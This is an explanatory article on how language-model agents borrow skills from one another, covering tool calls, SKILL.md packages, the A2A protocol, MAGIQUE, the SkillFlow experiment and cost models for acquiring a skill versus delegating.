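# How language-model agents acquire skills from other agents

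## Agents, tools and skills

A language-model agent is software that carries out a task in several steps, using a language model to choose each step. Some agents edit and test programs, while others book meetings or search the web. An agent's abilities depend partly on its model and partly on the functions the model can call, such as one for sending an email or one for reading a calendar. When an agent lacks a function it needs, it can ask another agent to do that part of the work, or it can gain the function by writing it or copying it from elsewhere. Researchers have begun to study what agents copy from each other, when copying helps, and what can go wrong.

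### How an agent calls a tool

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The model inside an agent is called its backbone model, and on its own it can only write. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, explains that the model writes a request and ordinary software acts on it. The functions a model can request are called tools, and each has a name, a description and defined inputs and outputs.

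The exchange is a loop, and OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop for its models. The software sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with either a finished answer or a tool call, which is a short structured message that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. The model then either calls another tool or answers. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* therefore defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model.

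*SkillFlow* (Tagkopoulos, Li and Tagkopoulos, 2025), an early experiment with agents that give functions to each other, includes the request "Go for a coffee with Bob where the traffic is light." Suppose a user types this to a calendar assistant that can add events but has no function for checking traffic. Its model learned a lot about traffic in training, but nothing about traffic this afternoon. The assistant can either say that it doesn't know where traffic is light or guess.

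Now suppose someone adds a function called get_traffic, which takes a place and returns how busy the roads around it are. The next time the user asks, get_traffic is in the model's list of functions. The model calls it for two cafés, gets back "heavy" for the first and "light" for the second, and then calls the calendar function to book the second café.

The model's weights, the numbers set by training that govern how it responds, did not change between the two attempts. The addition worked because the list of tools is not part of the model. The software usually declares the tools again with each request, and OpenAI also lets it load more partway through an interaction. A new function's code goes where the software can run it, and its declaration (name, description, inputs) goes where the model can read it. Anthropic points out that Claude never receives the code of a developer's function,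 only the declaration and whatever the function returns. A model can therefore use a function without seeing its code, but it may not use a working function that is poorly described.

For a few common operations, such as editing files, Anthropic trained Claude on the exact declarations that developers use, and reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom ones that do the same job. A model can use a function added at runtime immediately, but it hasn't been trained on that function's declaration and may call it less reliably.

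It also takes up room in the context window, which has to hold everything the model reads: the instructions, the conversation, the tool declarations and the results that come back. Engineers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a window of one million tokens for that model, released in September 2026. That is about 2,500 pages by the rule of thumb in Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, which equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages.

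Problems start well before the context window is full. Anthropic says that models generally recall material from the context less accurately as it grows. It also lists bloated tool sets, which make it unclear which tool to use, among the most common failures it sees. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, though it calls this a soft suggestion. It also bills function declarations as input. Giving an agent every function it might ever need would therefore add to the cost of every request and make the agent worse at choosing among them, so it is better to add functions as tasks require them.

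### What counts as a skill

A skill is a reusable procedure that an agent keeps outside its model's weights. That is close to the plain definition that Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, gives after surveying 124 papers, all but 21 of them from 2026. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, offer a stricter one. They write a skill as four parts, S = (C, π, T, R):

- C, the applicability condition, takes what the agent observes and what it is trying to do, and returns yes or no.
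- π, the policy, picks the next action from the current observation and the history so far. It may also pick another skill.
- T, the termination condition, decides when the skill has finished, whether or not it succeeded.
- R, the interface, holds the name, the inputs and the form of the result, so that something else can call the skill.

A skill for arranging a coffee would have all four parts. It applies when the user asks to meet somebody. Its policy looks up cafés, checks the roads and proposes a time, and it stops when both people accept or no free slot remains. Its interface might take a person and a date. Jiang and colleagues argue that all four are necessary because without the termination condition T, for example, a caller would have no signal to resume its own work.

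By this measure get_traffic is only a tool, because it makes one call, returns one answer and decides nothing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction, in which a tool exposes an operation and a skill packages the know-how for using it. Tagkopoulos and colleagues call get_traffic a skill, which is defensible if tools and skills are separated by use rather than content, as Li does. Li counts a function as a tool if somebody supplies it from outside and the agent merely calls it, but as a skill if it belongs to a store that changes as the agent learns. Li's distinction is more helpful for understanding borrowing, because a calendar assistant that takes get_traffic from another agent has changed its store, however simple the function is.

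Two forms of skill matter most when agents borrow skills from each other. One is a short code function, such as get_traffic, which runs the same way whichever model calls it and which programmers can test with ordinary methods. The other is a package consisting mainly of written instructions.

### The SKILL.md package

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the package format on October 16. The company released it as an open standard on December 18, and by December 20 the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) had noted that it had appeared in the documentation for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A package written for one company's agent was now compatible, at least in format, with a rival's.

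Anthropic compares writing a skill to putting together an onboarding guide for a new hire. Physically it is a folder, and the one file it must contain is called SKILL.md. Under the rules in Agent Skills' *Specification*, that file opens with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, which should cover both what the skill does and when to use it. Instructions in ordinary prose follow, with no restrictions on their format. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. For the coffee request, a SKILL.md file might look like this:

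```
---
name: coffee-meeting
description: Finds a café and a time for two people to meet.
  Use when the user wants to have coffee with someone.
---
1. List cafés that both people can reach.
2. Run scripts/get_traffic.py for each café.
3. Drop any café where the traffic is heavy.
4. Offer the other person two times. If they refuse both,
   read references/rescheduling.md.
```

The earlier code function is now a script inside the package, and the surrounding text explains when to run it and what to do with the result.

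Agents load such a package in stages, which keeps the context from filling up. When a session starts, the software gives the model only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens each. If the model judges that a task matches a description, the agent reads the rest of SKILL.md. The recommended length for this file under the Agent Skills rules is less than 5,000 tokens. The agent opens the other files only if the instructions refer to them. At those sizes, 200 installed skills take up about 20,000 tokens at the start. Loading all their instructions could take a million tokens, which would fill Claude Fable 5.1's context window.

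Anthropic illustrates the stages with a skill for handling PDF documents. When a user asks the agent to fill in a form, the model already has the skill's description in its context, so it opens SKILL.md, which points to a separate file, forms.md, for form-filling. The model then opens that file too. It would not load forms.md for other PDF tasks. The package also includes a Python script that extracts a form's fields, which the agent can run without reading either the script or the PDF into its context. Destefanis (2026) explains in *Authoring Agent Skills* that only the script's output enters the context.

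Destefanis also notes that using a skill is much less certain than an ordinary function call. Unless the user invokes a skill by name, the model has to choose it from its description, and no compiler checks that choice. If the description is vague, the skill may never load, and nobody gets an error message. Even after loading the skill, the model may follow its instructions badly. Destefanis calls a skill "inert text until a model reads it", so testing a skill always means testing it together with a model, over several runs. The bundled scripts are the exception, because they are ordinary code.

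Researchers also use the word "skill" for other things. Li includes short written lessons that an agent draws from its past mistakes, workflow graphs that show steps and the links between them, and learned adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model through training. Stored records of past attempts and bare labels for what an agent can supposedly do are borderline cases. Adapters are poorly suited to borrowing because they work only with compatible base models and nobody can read them to find out what they do. A label contains no procedure to copy. Functions and packages are text, which one agent can send to another and a person can inspect.

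### Where a new skill comes from

According to Tagkopoulos and colleagues, an agent can develop a skill itself, fetch it from a central store, or get it from another agent that already has it. Much of the literature, including *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skills on GitHub, instead uses "acquisition" to mean how skills are first created. Zhou and colleagues classify acquisition in that sense by whether the skill is made from expert knowledge, past runs, the task at hand, or existing documents and code. When an agent borrows a skill, acquisition means taking a copy that the agent can then run itself.

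*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early agent that builds its own library of programs. The researchers connected GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools from them. The software prompted GPT-4 for a task suited to the agent's situation, and then for a program to carry it out. It ran the program in the game and returned any errors and game messages, such as a report of two missing planks. GPT-4 then revised the program, and a second instance of GPT-4 judged whether the task was done. If it was, the software added the program to the library with a description. If the task was still not done after four rounds, the agent moved on to another. For each later task, the software put the five most relevant programs from the library in the prompt, so that new programs could build on old ones. The researchers did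 not change GPT-4's weights.

The researchers then emptied Voyager's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, with three attempts at each. With its skill library, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts, taking 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average, depending on the task. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 attempts but took 26 to 36 rounds on average. The library mostly saved time for Voyager, the agent that had written it.

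The more suggestive result came from AutoGPT, a different agent design that the researchers had rebuilt on GPT-4 for comparison. It failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's library. Programs that one agent had written were therefore of some use to another, but the evidence is weak because there were few attempts, both agents used the same model, and the researchers moved the library across by hand. AutoGPT with the library also did far worse than Voyager without it, so Voyager's routine of checking and revising its programs probably mattered more than the programs it had stored.

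A shared library makes that kind of transfer routine. Many agents load skills from it, and people or agents contribute to it. The public libraries that Zhou and colleagues list range from about 40,000 packages to more than 700,000. A person can install skills before work starts, or the agent can search for them itself. In *Skill-Venus* (2026), searching is itself a skill, with instructions on when to search and how to phrase what is missing. The agent reads the names and descriptions in the results, chooses a package, fetches it in full and continues the task.

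The remaining source is another agent running at the same time. The provider is the agent that hands over the skill, and the borrower is the one that takes it. In the experiment by Tagkopoulos and colleagues, the calendar assistant starts without get_traffic, which a second agent has. The assistant asks for the code, adds it to its own functions and from then on checks traffic itself. Few experiments have agents trade functions directly. Most of the evidence on borrowed skills comes from shared libraries, where the agent that wrote a skill may have stopped running long before another agent loads it. Unlike a library, a live provider can also keep the function, look up the traffic and send back only the answer. This is delegation, and the assistant will have to ask again the next time it needs traffic information.

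## Acquiring a skill compared with asking for help

An agent has acquired a skill from another agent if it can run the procedure on new inputs without the provider. One can test this by switching the provider off and giving the agent a new case. For example, a calendar assistant with its own copy of get_traffic can check the traffic to a new café tomorrow, even if the agent that supplied the function no longer exists. The assistant has acquired the skill even if it uses the function badly, and whether or not the provider keeps a copy.

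An assistant that delegates a task fails the check because it has only received answers. An agent that writes its own function, as Voyager did in Minecraft, passes, but it never had a provider. An agent that borrows a function doesn't have to write or debug it, but it also takes on any mistakes the provider made.

Like acquiring a skill, training lets an agent work alone, but it puts the new ability in the model's weights. *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent* (Xu, Fang et al., 2026) lists several methods that train one model to reproduce the behaviour of a whole team of agents. Nobody can copy a single ability out of those weights and give it to an agent with a different model, whereas a skill acquired from another agent can be deleted or passed on by itself.

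### Borderline cases

An assistant that copies an answer has clearly not acquired a skill. If it saves a message that Mill Street is quiet, it can repeat the message without asking the provider again, but the message doesn't cover any other street and may be wrong by evening.

Delegation is harder to spot when the assistant has a function that calls the provider's server. Suppose the provider sends the assistant a few lines of code that forward each question to the provider and return its reply. The assistant now has get_traffic in its list of functions, and its model calls it exactly as it would call a full copy, since the model receives only the function's declaration. But the assistant is still delegating, because the function stops working when the provider does.

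Many tools work in roughly this way. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which AI applications connect to servers that offer tools. The application can read a tool's description and call the tool, while the code stays on the server. Whether the agent has acquired such a tool depends on who runs the server. If the assistant's owner installs a copy of the server software, the assistant no longer needs the provider, though it may still depend on others. For example, a copy of get_traffic that takes its data from the city's traffic service still needs that service, but not the agent it came from.

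An agent acquires a skill from a tutorial only if it keeps the procedure somewhere it can find again, such as a SKILL.md file. Suppose the provider explains in a message how to look up traffic on a public website. The assistant can follow the explanation as long as it remains in the context window, even if the provider is no longer available. If the session ends and nothing has saved the text, the assistant loses the explanation.

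*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies, includes an example of teaching by conversation. The researchers prompted an agent called Doug, which had learned to download research papers, to teach another agent, Mira, which ran on a differently configured system. Some of Doug's steps failed there, so the two agents worked out how their environments differed and adapted the instructions until they solved the task. Mira also gained the use of a browser for later tasks, which is the part that would count as acquiring a skill. This is a single case prompted by researchers, but the skill passed directly between two running agents without a shared library.

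### Skills in the Agent2Agent protocol

"Skill" has another meaning in the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that lets agents from different companies find each other and hand over tasks. More than 150 organisations back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). An A2A agent can publish an Agent Card, a file that describes the agent and lists what it can do as "skills". Jones and Blount warn that such a skill is "not to be confused with an Agent Skill", meaning the SKILL.md package.

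Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the protocol's definitions, gives each skill eight fields: an identifier, a name, a description, keywords, example requests, input formats, output formats and security requirements. There is no field for code or instructions, and the reference calls skills "largely a descriptive concept". A traffic agent's entry might include the name "Traffic lookup" and the example "How busy is Mill Street?" The calendar assistant could read the whole entry and still be unable to look up traffic itself. The entry mainly advertises the skill to other agents, which read the list when they decide where to send work. For this reason, the Agentic AI Foundation calls the examples "closer to product copy than to documentation".

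The protocol's operations don't let an agent fetch a skill from another agent either. Google Cloud lists eleven operations, which send messages, follow or cancel tasks, manage notifications and fetch a fuller version of the Agent Card. The omission is deliberate, because the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes "Opaque Execution" among its guiding principles so that agents can cooperate without sharing their plans or the implementations of their tools.

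Jones and Blount give the example of a restaurant's agent that orders an ingredient from a supplier's agent. If the ingredient is out of stock, the supplier's agent may suggest a substitute. The restaurant gets an ingredient it can use but doesn't learn how the supplier chooses substitutes, and the supplier may prefer to keep that private.

An agent could acquire a skill through A2A, because A2A messages and task results can carry files. It could ask another agent for the code of a function and receive it as the result of a task. However, the two agents' developers would have to decide for themselves how the borrower checks the file, installs it and declares it to its model.

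Other proposals use similarly ambiguous terms. *Capability Internet* (2026), which sets out a network design for agents, uses "capability exchange" to cover finding another agent's capability, getting permission to call it, combining it with others and settling the cost. An agent in such a network would be able to use a capability without getting a copy of it.

### MAGIQUE and the atomic agent

Agents that hand each other working code are much older than language models. *Dynamic Skills Learning* (Routier, Mathieu and Secq, 2001) described MAGIQUE, a Java system that did this with agents that were ordinary programs. A skill was "a coherent set of abilities", in practice a software component with functions that the agent could call. It could be as simple as adding two integers.

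Routier and colleagues wanted to build every agent from the same starting point, which they called an atomic agent. It has only two skills, one for communicating with other agents and one for acquiring new skills. They argued that these two are necessary and sufficient:

- An agent that cannot acquire skills is an empty shell, since it can never perform any task.
- An agent that cannot communicate has no way to get a skill from anyone else.
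- An agent with both can contact an agent that has the skill it wants and acquire a copy. By repeating this, it can gain any ability.

When a program asked for a skill, its MAGIQUE agent used its own copy if it had one. Otherwise, by default, the agent delegated the request to a direct contact that had the skill, or passed it through a hierarchy of supervisors until it reached an agent that could do the job. The programmer wrote the request the same way in every case and did not need to know which agent would carry it out.

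An agent could instead acquire the skill by calling a function named learnSkill with the names of the skill and the teacher. The teacher's side then sent the skill's bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program, which any machine with the Java runtime can execute. The transfer took place while both agents were running. They could be on different machines, and the learner's machine did not need the code beforehand. After that, the same request in the learner's program ran the local copy.

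Routier and colleagues gave two reasons for an agent to learn a skill rather than delegate the task. Delegation adds overhead, such as communication, and depends on the other agent's "good will". An agent that often needs the same task done may therefore be better off with its own copy of the skill. Teaching a skill can also help the agent that provides it. An agent that gets too many requests for a skill can teach it to others so that they handle some of them, and an agent that is about to leave the system can first pass on a skill that the rest rely on. Agents on devices with little memory can load a skill when they need it and drop it afterwards.

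A MAGIQUE teacher could also lose the skill it taught. The researchers built a conferencing application in which the speaker's agent held a "remote control" skill. When the speaker passed the control to a listener, the listener's agent gained the code and the speaker's agent lost it. The skill was more a permission than know-how, and transferring it would have been pointless if both agents had kept it.

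### Are two skills enough?

Routier and colleagues' claim that the two skills are necessary holds only for borrowing from another agent. Voyager gained new programs with no other agent to learn from. This does not contradict their claim, because they explicitly set aside learning by observation or by algorithm.

The claim that they are sufficient has more serious gaps. Two atomic agents alone in a system could talk without ever learning anything, because neither has a skill to teach. Someone has to write the first copy of every skill. Routier and colleagues partly address this in a footnote, where they suggest treating the programmer as another agent. The argument then holds, but only because the system now includes a teacher who can write skills from scratch.

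An atomic agent also needs rules for when to acquire a skill, which MAGIQUE leaves to the programmer to write. Without such a rule, an agent would never call learnSkill, even if another agent were willing to teach it. If these rules count as a skill, another agent might teach them, but that agent would have to start the exchange because the atomic agent would have no rule telling it to ask. In practice, the code for MAGIQUE's standard agent installs seven skills at the start. Two deal with acquiring skills, and the rest handle jobs such as connecting to other agents and shutting agents down.

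The largest gap is that an agent can have a skill's code and still be unable to use it. A function that reads a camera image does nothing for an agent without a camera. *RELIC* (2026), a study of cooperating agents, formalizes this by treating agent i's skill as a function π<sub>i</sub> : X<sub>i</sub> → A<sub>i</sub>, which takes the inputs available to that agent and returns one of its actions. An agent j with different sensors or different access to information cannot call π<sub>i</sub> through its own interface, however good the strategy is. The agents in *RELIC* don't share their programs, but they can receive written principles drawn from what worked for others. An agent still needs a program that fits its own inputs to use such a principle, so it partly borrows the skill and partly writes its own.

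So the two skills are enough only when a teacher already has the skill to be learned, something prompts the transfer, and the learner can supply what the code needs. Much of this was true in MAGIQUE because all its agents ran on the same kind of platform.

### Turning a team into one agent

MAGIQUE's skills were all code. A language-model agent does much of its work by following written instructions, and it is less obvious that a job such as criticising another agent's work can move in the same way. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, a separate paper from the *Dynamic Agent Skills* survey, examined when one agent can take over the jobs of a whole team. The agents in this work do not trade skills, and they do not use a shared library. Instead, Li describes a procedure for converting the team's instructions into skills:

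1. Split each agent's role description into separate abilities, such as reviewing code or fetching weather data.
2. Decide whether each ability needs an outside tool or only the model's own reasoning, and write a description and instructions for it.
3. Replace the messages between agents with requirements on each skill's output, so that the next skill can use it.

Li considers a conversion faithful if, for every input x, the single agent gives each possible output y with the same probability as the team: P<sub>team</sub>(y | x) = P<sub>single</sub>(y | x). Li proposes that a faithful conversion exists if and only if the team meets three conditions:

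- **Sequence:** the agents' interactions can go one after another without losing information.
- **Shared history:** each agent's output depends only on a history that all of them can see.
- **Same backbone:** all the agents use the same underlying model.

A team of specialists who each pass their work to the next meets these conditions. According to Li, a writer and a critic who take turns also meet them, but Li's formal wording rules out loops, so each round would have to count as a separate step.

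The shared-history condition fails when agents hold private information. Suppose two assistants are arranging a coffee, and each can see only its own user's calendar. A single agent could take over both assistants' skills, but it would either see both calendars or lack information it needs. The condition also fails when several agents answer the same question independently and the team picks the best answer. A single agent that writes five answers in a row sees the earlier ones as it writes the later ones, so the answers are not independent.

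The same-backbone condition matters most for written instructions. If a critic runs on a stronger model than the borrower, the borrower can copy the critic's instructions but not its judgement. Code functions such as get_traffic largely avoid this problem. The conditions are stricter than ordinary borrowing requires, because an agent may find a skill useful without reproducing everything its previous owner did.

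*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) has a proof that helps to show where Li's conditions fall short. In the proof, a single model plays each agent in turn, in a separate step, with that agent's instructions and the history that the agent would have seen. The single model and the team produce the same distribution of transcripts if tools behave predictably, the choice of which agent goes next depends only on visible information, and the random choices in the model's output match. This is because both arrangements give the same model the same text at every step.

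Li's single agent instead receives the instructions for all the roles at once and does the whole job in one call to the model. The verifier's instructions are therefore in the context while the model is solving the problem, and they may change the solution. Li's three conditions do not rule this out, so they can't guarantee that the agent will behave exactly like the team. It takes an experiment to find out how close it comes.

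### What the experiments found

Li ran that experiment with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on three standard tests. GSM8K has school mathematics problems, HumanEval has short Python programming tasks, and HotpotQA has questions that require facts from several passages. Each team had three or four agents, and each agent made its own call to the model.

| Test | Roles in the team | Accuracy, team → single agent | Tokens per task | Delay |
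|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Decompose, solve, verify | 94% → 92% | 1,407 → 616 | 10.6 s → 7.5 s |
| HumanEval | Write, criticise, refine | 100% → 100% | 1,400 → 749 | 7.2 s → 3.0 s |
| HotpotQA | Plan, retrieve, reason, combine | 84% → 88% | 4,359 → 1,816 | 11.7 s → 4.6 s |

The single agent's accuracy ranged from 2 points below the team's to 4 points above it. On average, it used about 54% fewer tokens and took 50% less time. Li attributes the token savings to not sending the same task description and intermediate results to each agent in turn.

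The accuracy results are weaker than they look. Li scored HumanEval on whether the code was valid Python, not on whether it did what the task asked, so the two perfect scores are almost no evidence of programming ability. Li also doesn't state how many questions each test used. The percentages would fit 50 per test, in which case the differences would be one question on GSM8K and two on HotpotQA. The skills were all instructions for reasoning and used no outside tools. Each agent had only three or four skills, far fewer than the number at which Li found that models begin to choose the wrong one.

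*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* offers a better test of programming. It also used GPT-4o-mini, but it scored HumanEval on whether the model's first program was correct. Two automatically designed teams scored 90.1% and 91.6%, and a single agent that took over their roles scored 91.1% and 92.1%. On HotpotQA, the single agent matched one team's score of 73.5 but scored 68.4 against the other team's 72.1. That other team also led by about 2 points on a mathematics test and a reading test. So one agent can often do the work of several copies of the same model, but replacing some teams lowers scores more than replacing others.

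A single model cannot reproduce a team that mixes different models, but it is less clear how much it loses as a result. In a pilot experiment, *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* combined GPT-4o-mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Across six tests, the mixed team never beat the best same-model arrangement by more than 0.4 points, and on three it did worse by 2 points or more. The experiment covered only one automatically designed team, and a better mix of models could do more.

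### Which parts of a job to copy

An agent that can take over a whole job may still do better taking over only part of it. Xu and colleagues tested a conversion method modelled on Li's, using published multi-step systems for data analysis and agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. On textbook problems in estimating cause and effect, the agent chose the correct method 61.5% of the time without the converted skill and 82.1% with it. But on Sachs, a dataset for working out which variables influence which, the agent's score fell from 86.9 to 67.0 with the skill.

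Xu and colleagues then separated two kinds of content in a skill. Tools and factual knowledge add to what an agent can do, while "pipeline guidance" sets out which steps to take and in what order. They compared skills with the same tools and knowledge, with and without the guidance. On the textbook problems, guidance improved the choice of method by 19.6 points on a normalised scale but worsened numerical accuracy by 10.3 points. A plausible explanation is that only certain methods count as correct, whereas several can get close to the right number. A fixed procedure would then help an agent find the correct method but also stop it from trying others that would have given a better estimate.

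They also found a way to predict, before writing the skill, which of these will happen. They run the agent several times on the same question and measure how much each pair of runs differs in approach and in score. They then calculate F = 1 − ρ, where ρ is the rank correlation between those two differences. If F is close to 0, pairs that differ more in approach also differ more in score, so the approach matters. If F is close to 1, the two differences have little connection. On the same set of runs, F was 0.10 for choosing the method and 1.03 for numerical accuracy. Across 16 comparisons, the benefit of guidance fell as F rose, with a correlation of −0.80. Their conversion method therefore copies guidance only when F is low, but keeps all the tools and knowledge that pass its checks.

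## How a skill passes between two running agents, and when it pays

The single agents in these experiments got their skills from researchers before they started work. In SkillFlow, an agent discovers partway through a job that it lacks a function and copies the code from another agent running at the same time. Tagkopoulos and colleagues first published this system in April 2025 (a later version with the same name searches a large library instead). The April 2025 version is still the clearest experiment on direct copying, and it includes a cost model that helps show when copying is cheaper than asking for help.

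### How SkillFlow copies a function

Every SkillFlow agent has a skill register, which is its own record of which agents have which skills. It also has a network address where its software listens for messages. When a user asks the calendar assistant for a coffee with Bob where the traffic is light, the exchange goes like this:

1. The assistant's model works out which skills the request needs. If it needs none, the assistant simply answers.
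2. The software checks whether the assistant already has those skills, and finds that get_traffic is missing.
3. A script searches the assistant's register for an agent that has it.
4. The assistant's model writes that agent a short, polite message asking for the code and a brief description of what it does.
5. The provider sends back the function as plain text.
6. The assistant's software parses the text and stores the function with the rest of the assistant's code.
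7. Both agents update their registers to show that the assistant now has get_traffic.
8. The agents restart so that the new function is available, and the assistant carries out the user's request.

The language model handles the reading and writing, and ordinary code does the rest. The researchers also prompt the model to sort incoming messages into requests for code, messages that contain Python code, and everything else, so that a provider can recognise a request and a borrower can recognise the reply.

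The assistant could ask for the skill with a fixed command instead of a plain-language message, since by the fourth step it already has the names of the provider and the function. MAGIQUE agents made the same request with one call to learnSkill. Writing a message takes an extra model call, and the provider may misread it. But an agent built by somebody else could understand a plain request without supporting a special command. The experiments didn't test this, since all the agents ran SkillFlow.

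The published algorithm also has no step for handling a register that lists no owner, a provider that refuses, or code that doesn't run. Tagkopoulos and colleagues mention that an agent could broadcast its request to the whole network, but the algorithm doesn't include this. The assistant adds the function without any test, although the researchers acknowledge that a provider could send malware.

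The registers may also become outdated. Only the two agents in an exchange update theirs, so a third agent's register still names only the original provider. This hardly matters with three agents, but in a large network, most requests for a popular skill could keep going to its first owner even after many others had copies.

### The calendar test

Tagkopoulos and colleagues tested SkillFlow with a calendar assistant and two provider agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The assistant could update its user's calendar but had none of the seven functions it might need to borrow. One provider had get_weather and two functions for finding and booking fishing spots. The other had get_traffic, get_coffee_shops and two functions for finding and booking restaurants.

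The researchers generated 20 tasks from templates and ran the test 20 times, measuring how long the assistant took. For comparison, they also had the assistant ask the providers for help whenever a task needed one of their functions.

With SkillFlow, the assistant was significantly faster from the fourth task onwards (p = 0.0064). After all 20 tasks, SkillFlow had cut run time by 46.4%. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 24.8% with the same p-value, so that figure is almost certainly the saving after four tasks. The abstract also claims a gain in "time and cost", but the calendar test measured only time.

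The saving grew because the assistant had to request each function only once. The plotted time is an average over all tasks completed so far, including the early ones, when the assistant was still collecting functions. If the 46.4% comes from that running average, the saving on the later tasks alone was probably larger.

The result is convincing but narrow. Running a local function was faster than holding a conversation with another agent, as expected, since every message needs a call to a language model. The researchers didn't test a delegating assistant that calls a function on the provider's server directly, which could avoid most of the conversation. They also didn't report whether the assistant did the tasks any better, and the providers shared their code for free.

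### How many uses pay for a skill

The cost model adds a price. It has three costs for each skill: c for communicating with the other agent, e for executing the skill, and b for buying it. The two agents pay them as follows:

| Event | Borrower pays | Provider pays |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for help, each time | c | c + e |
| Acquiring the skill and using it once | b + c + e | c |
| Using the acquired skill again | e | 0 |

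An agent that needs the skill n times pays nc if it asks every time. If it acquires the skill, it pays b + c once and e for each use, or b + c + ne in total. Acquiring is cheaper when

b + c + ne < nc, or b + c < n(c − e).

If c is greater than e, this means

n > (b + c) / (c − e).

An agent never saves resources by acquiring a skill if each use of its own copy (e) takes at least as many resources as asking the other agent (c).

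Tagkopoulos and colleagues give detailed results for b = $14, e = $2 and c = $4. With these values, an agent breaks even after (14 + 4) / (4 − 2) = 9 uses, when it has paid $36 either way. From the tenth use, acquiring the skill is cheaper. An agent that divides its tasks equally among 20 such skills breaks even after about 180 tasks.

If the skill is free, the break-even point falls to 4 / 2 = 2 uses. It approaches a single use if running the skill costs much less than communicating. The calendar assistant may have benefited so early because it paid nothing for the code, and because running a simple function usually takes far less time than exchanging messages with another agent.

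Acquiring a skill also pays off after fewer uses if requests for help must pass through several agents. In *DecArena* (2026), an evaluation of decentralized teams, agents can contact only their immediate neighbours. They forward a request from neighbour to neighbour until it reaches an agent with the right resource, and then the result comes back without any agent acquiring a skill. If passing through several agents raised c from $4 to $12 in the example, the break-even point would fall from 9 uses to 2.6, even though fetching the skill would also cost more.

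The formula is only useful to an agent that can estimate n. A SkillFlow agent doesn't estimate it and requests the code the first time it needs a skill. By contrast, the agents in *COALESCE* (2025), a proposed framework for outsourcing work between agents, estimate the cost of doing a task themselves before they hand it to another agent.

An agent that can't predict how often it will need a skill could start by asking for help, then acquire the skill if it keeps needing it. Computer scientists call this choice the ski-rental problem, after a skier who must decide whether to rent or buy skis without knowing how long the season will last. In the example, an agent that asks nine times and acquires the skill on the tenth never pays more than about 1.5 times the cost of the best choice in hindsight. An agent that acquires the skill immediately and uses it only once pays $20, five times the $4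 that asking would have cost.

### The formula and the simulation

Tagkopoulos and colleagues ran a simulation and didn't publish this formula. The simulation used 400 questions, such as one about the current weather in New York City, and 20 mock skills that always returned the same text. They repeated it ten times for each combination of average costs. The table compares their results for b = $14, e = $2 and c = $4 with what the formula gives if the agent uses every skill equally often.

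| Cost of acquiring compared with asking | Formula | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower, after 100 tasks | 40% more | 40.1% more |
| Borrower, after 400 tasks | 27.5% less | 16.9% less |
| Both agents, after 100 tasks | 36% less | 37.0% less |
| Both agents, after 400 tasks | 69% less | 65.8% less |

Three of the four results are close to the formula's predictions, but the borrower saved much less after 400 tasks than predicted. The researchers drew each skill's costs at random from a bell curve and raised any communication or execution cost below $1 to $1, which probably explains the gap. This change increased the average execution cost more than the average communication cost, because the intended average for execution was $2, closer to the minimum than the $4 for communication. It therefore shrank the difference between c and e, on which the borrower's saving depends.

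How much the saving shrinks depends on how widely the costs vary. The paper lists a standard deviation of 10 for every cost. With that figure, the true averages would be about $5.50 for execution and $6.70 for communication, and the borrower would save less than 2% after 400 tasks. The reported dollar amounts fit much better if 10 is the variance, which makes the standard deviation about 3.2. The averages are then about $2.80 and $4.30, and by the formula the borrower saves 13% and the two agents together save 65%.

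This explains most of the gap, and chance in the random draws could account for the rest. It also suggests that the near-perfect match after 100 tasks was partly luck, because the corrected averages would make acquiring skills 51% more expensive at that point. The break-even point moves from 9 uses per skill to about 12.5, or from 180 tasks to about 250.

The costs are random, with a standard deviation of 3.2, so for roughly a third of the skills, executing the skill costs at least as much as asking another agent. The simulated agent bought these skills anyway and could never recover the money. An agent that checked the costs first would have saved more than 16.9%.

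The researchers also fixed the average price at $4 and varied the costs of communication and execution. After 400 tasks, acquiring broke even when the two costs were about equal. The formula gives a similar result. With 20 uses per skill and average costs that add up to $20, as in the main simulation, acquiring breaks even when communication costs only about 8% more than execution.

### Who pays for the work

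The condition that c must exceed e comes from an odd feature of the model. When an agent asks for help, the provider pays to execute the skill and charges nothing for it. The borrower is comparing free labour with doing the work itself. Suppose instead that the provider passes its execution cost on to the borrower. Asking then costs n(c + e), and acquiring is cheaper when

n > 1 + b/c.

Execution no longer affects the choice, because it uses the borrower's resources either way. In the example, acquiring the skill becomes the better choice from the fifth use rather than the tenth.

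In the model, the provider also has a strong reason to share the skill. Answering 20 requests costs it 20 × (4 + 2) = $120, whereas sending the code once costs $4. It would be better off giving the skill away, and could even pay the borrower to take it. Routier and colleagues had this situation in mind when they suggested that an overloaded MAGIQUE agent could teach its skill to others. This incentive doesn't explain why the provider would charge $14.

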